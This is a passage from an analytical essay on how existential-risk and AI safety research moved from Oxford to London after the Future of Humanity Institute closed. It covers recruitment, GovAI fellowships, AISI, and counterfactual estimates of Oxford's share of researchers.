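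Many of London's recruits may also be new to Britain. Elsey and Moss found that 34.1% of effective altruist respondents in Britain in 2024 had come from another country, compared with 12.4% of those in the United States. The British figure covers the whole movement and the whole country, so it is only suggestive. But it fits a field that recruits internationally, where a new London institute can hire from California or Berlin as easily as from Oxford.

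People entering the field can now also train in London. GovAI ran two rounds of fellowships there in 2025. That year's graduates of its fellowships, which also included a programme in Washington, went on to employers such as AISI and Google DeepMind. Its year-long research scholars also moved to AISI. GovAI expects its larger operations team to support up to 30 more staff over the coming years. People who enter the field through these programmes may never work in Oxford, where GovAI began.

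It's much harder to tell whether London hired people who would otherwise have gone to Oxford. The earlier estimate suggests that the freeze prevented FHI from hiring nearly 40 people. Some of them may have taken jobs at AISI, DeepMind or GovAI instead. If so, the university would be partly responsible for London's growth, even though these people's careers would show no connection to Oxford. But many of the 40 would have been philosophers, biologists or generalists, whom AISI might not have wanted, and London's employers needed far more than 40 people.

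### If the institutes had stayed open

London's growth began before FHI closed in April 2024. The government founded AISI in 2023, LISA opened that September, and OpenAI set up its London office the same year. GovAI had left the university in 2021, and its later reasons for choosing London would have applied even if FHI had stayed open.

American companies expanded in London for reasons that had little to do with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. TNW's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups* calls the city the most important AI hub outside the United States and predicts that office leasing will set another record in 2026. Most of the companies' offices are for building and selling AI, but they bring in engineers whom safety organisations can try to recruit. The companies also bid up salaries, which a government institute or a charity will struggle to match.

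Oxford would therefore have lost part of its share even if both institutes had stayed open. If FHI had kept 30 people after its AI governance team left, GPI had kept its last 16 researchers, and everything else had happened as it did, Oxford would have 72 researchers and a 26% share. That share is more than double the real one but far below 46%. If FHI had instead doubled from 30 to 60, roughly as GovAI did after the start of 2024, Oxford's share would be 34%. To stay at 46%, Oxford would have needed about 170 researchers, three times as many as in 2020.

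These figures may make the alternative, in which FHI and GPI stayed open, look better than it would have been. Open Philanthropy might not have paid for AIGI's programme if it had still been supporting FHI and GPI, and MacAskill might have had less reason to build a separate group at Forethought. FHI would also have competed with London employers for the same recruits, and if it had lost, it would have shrunk through resignations instead of a hiring ban.

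The closures shrank Oxford's existential-risk research community but probably did little to expand London's. The Faculty's earlier restrictions may have done more to expand it, if they made GovAI more willing to leave the university in 2021. A team inside an Oxford faculty could have opened a small London office but could hardly have moved its headquarters there.
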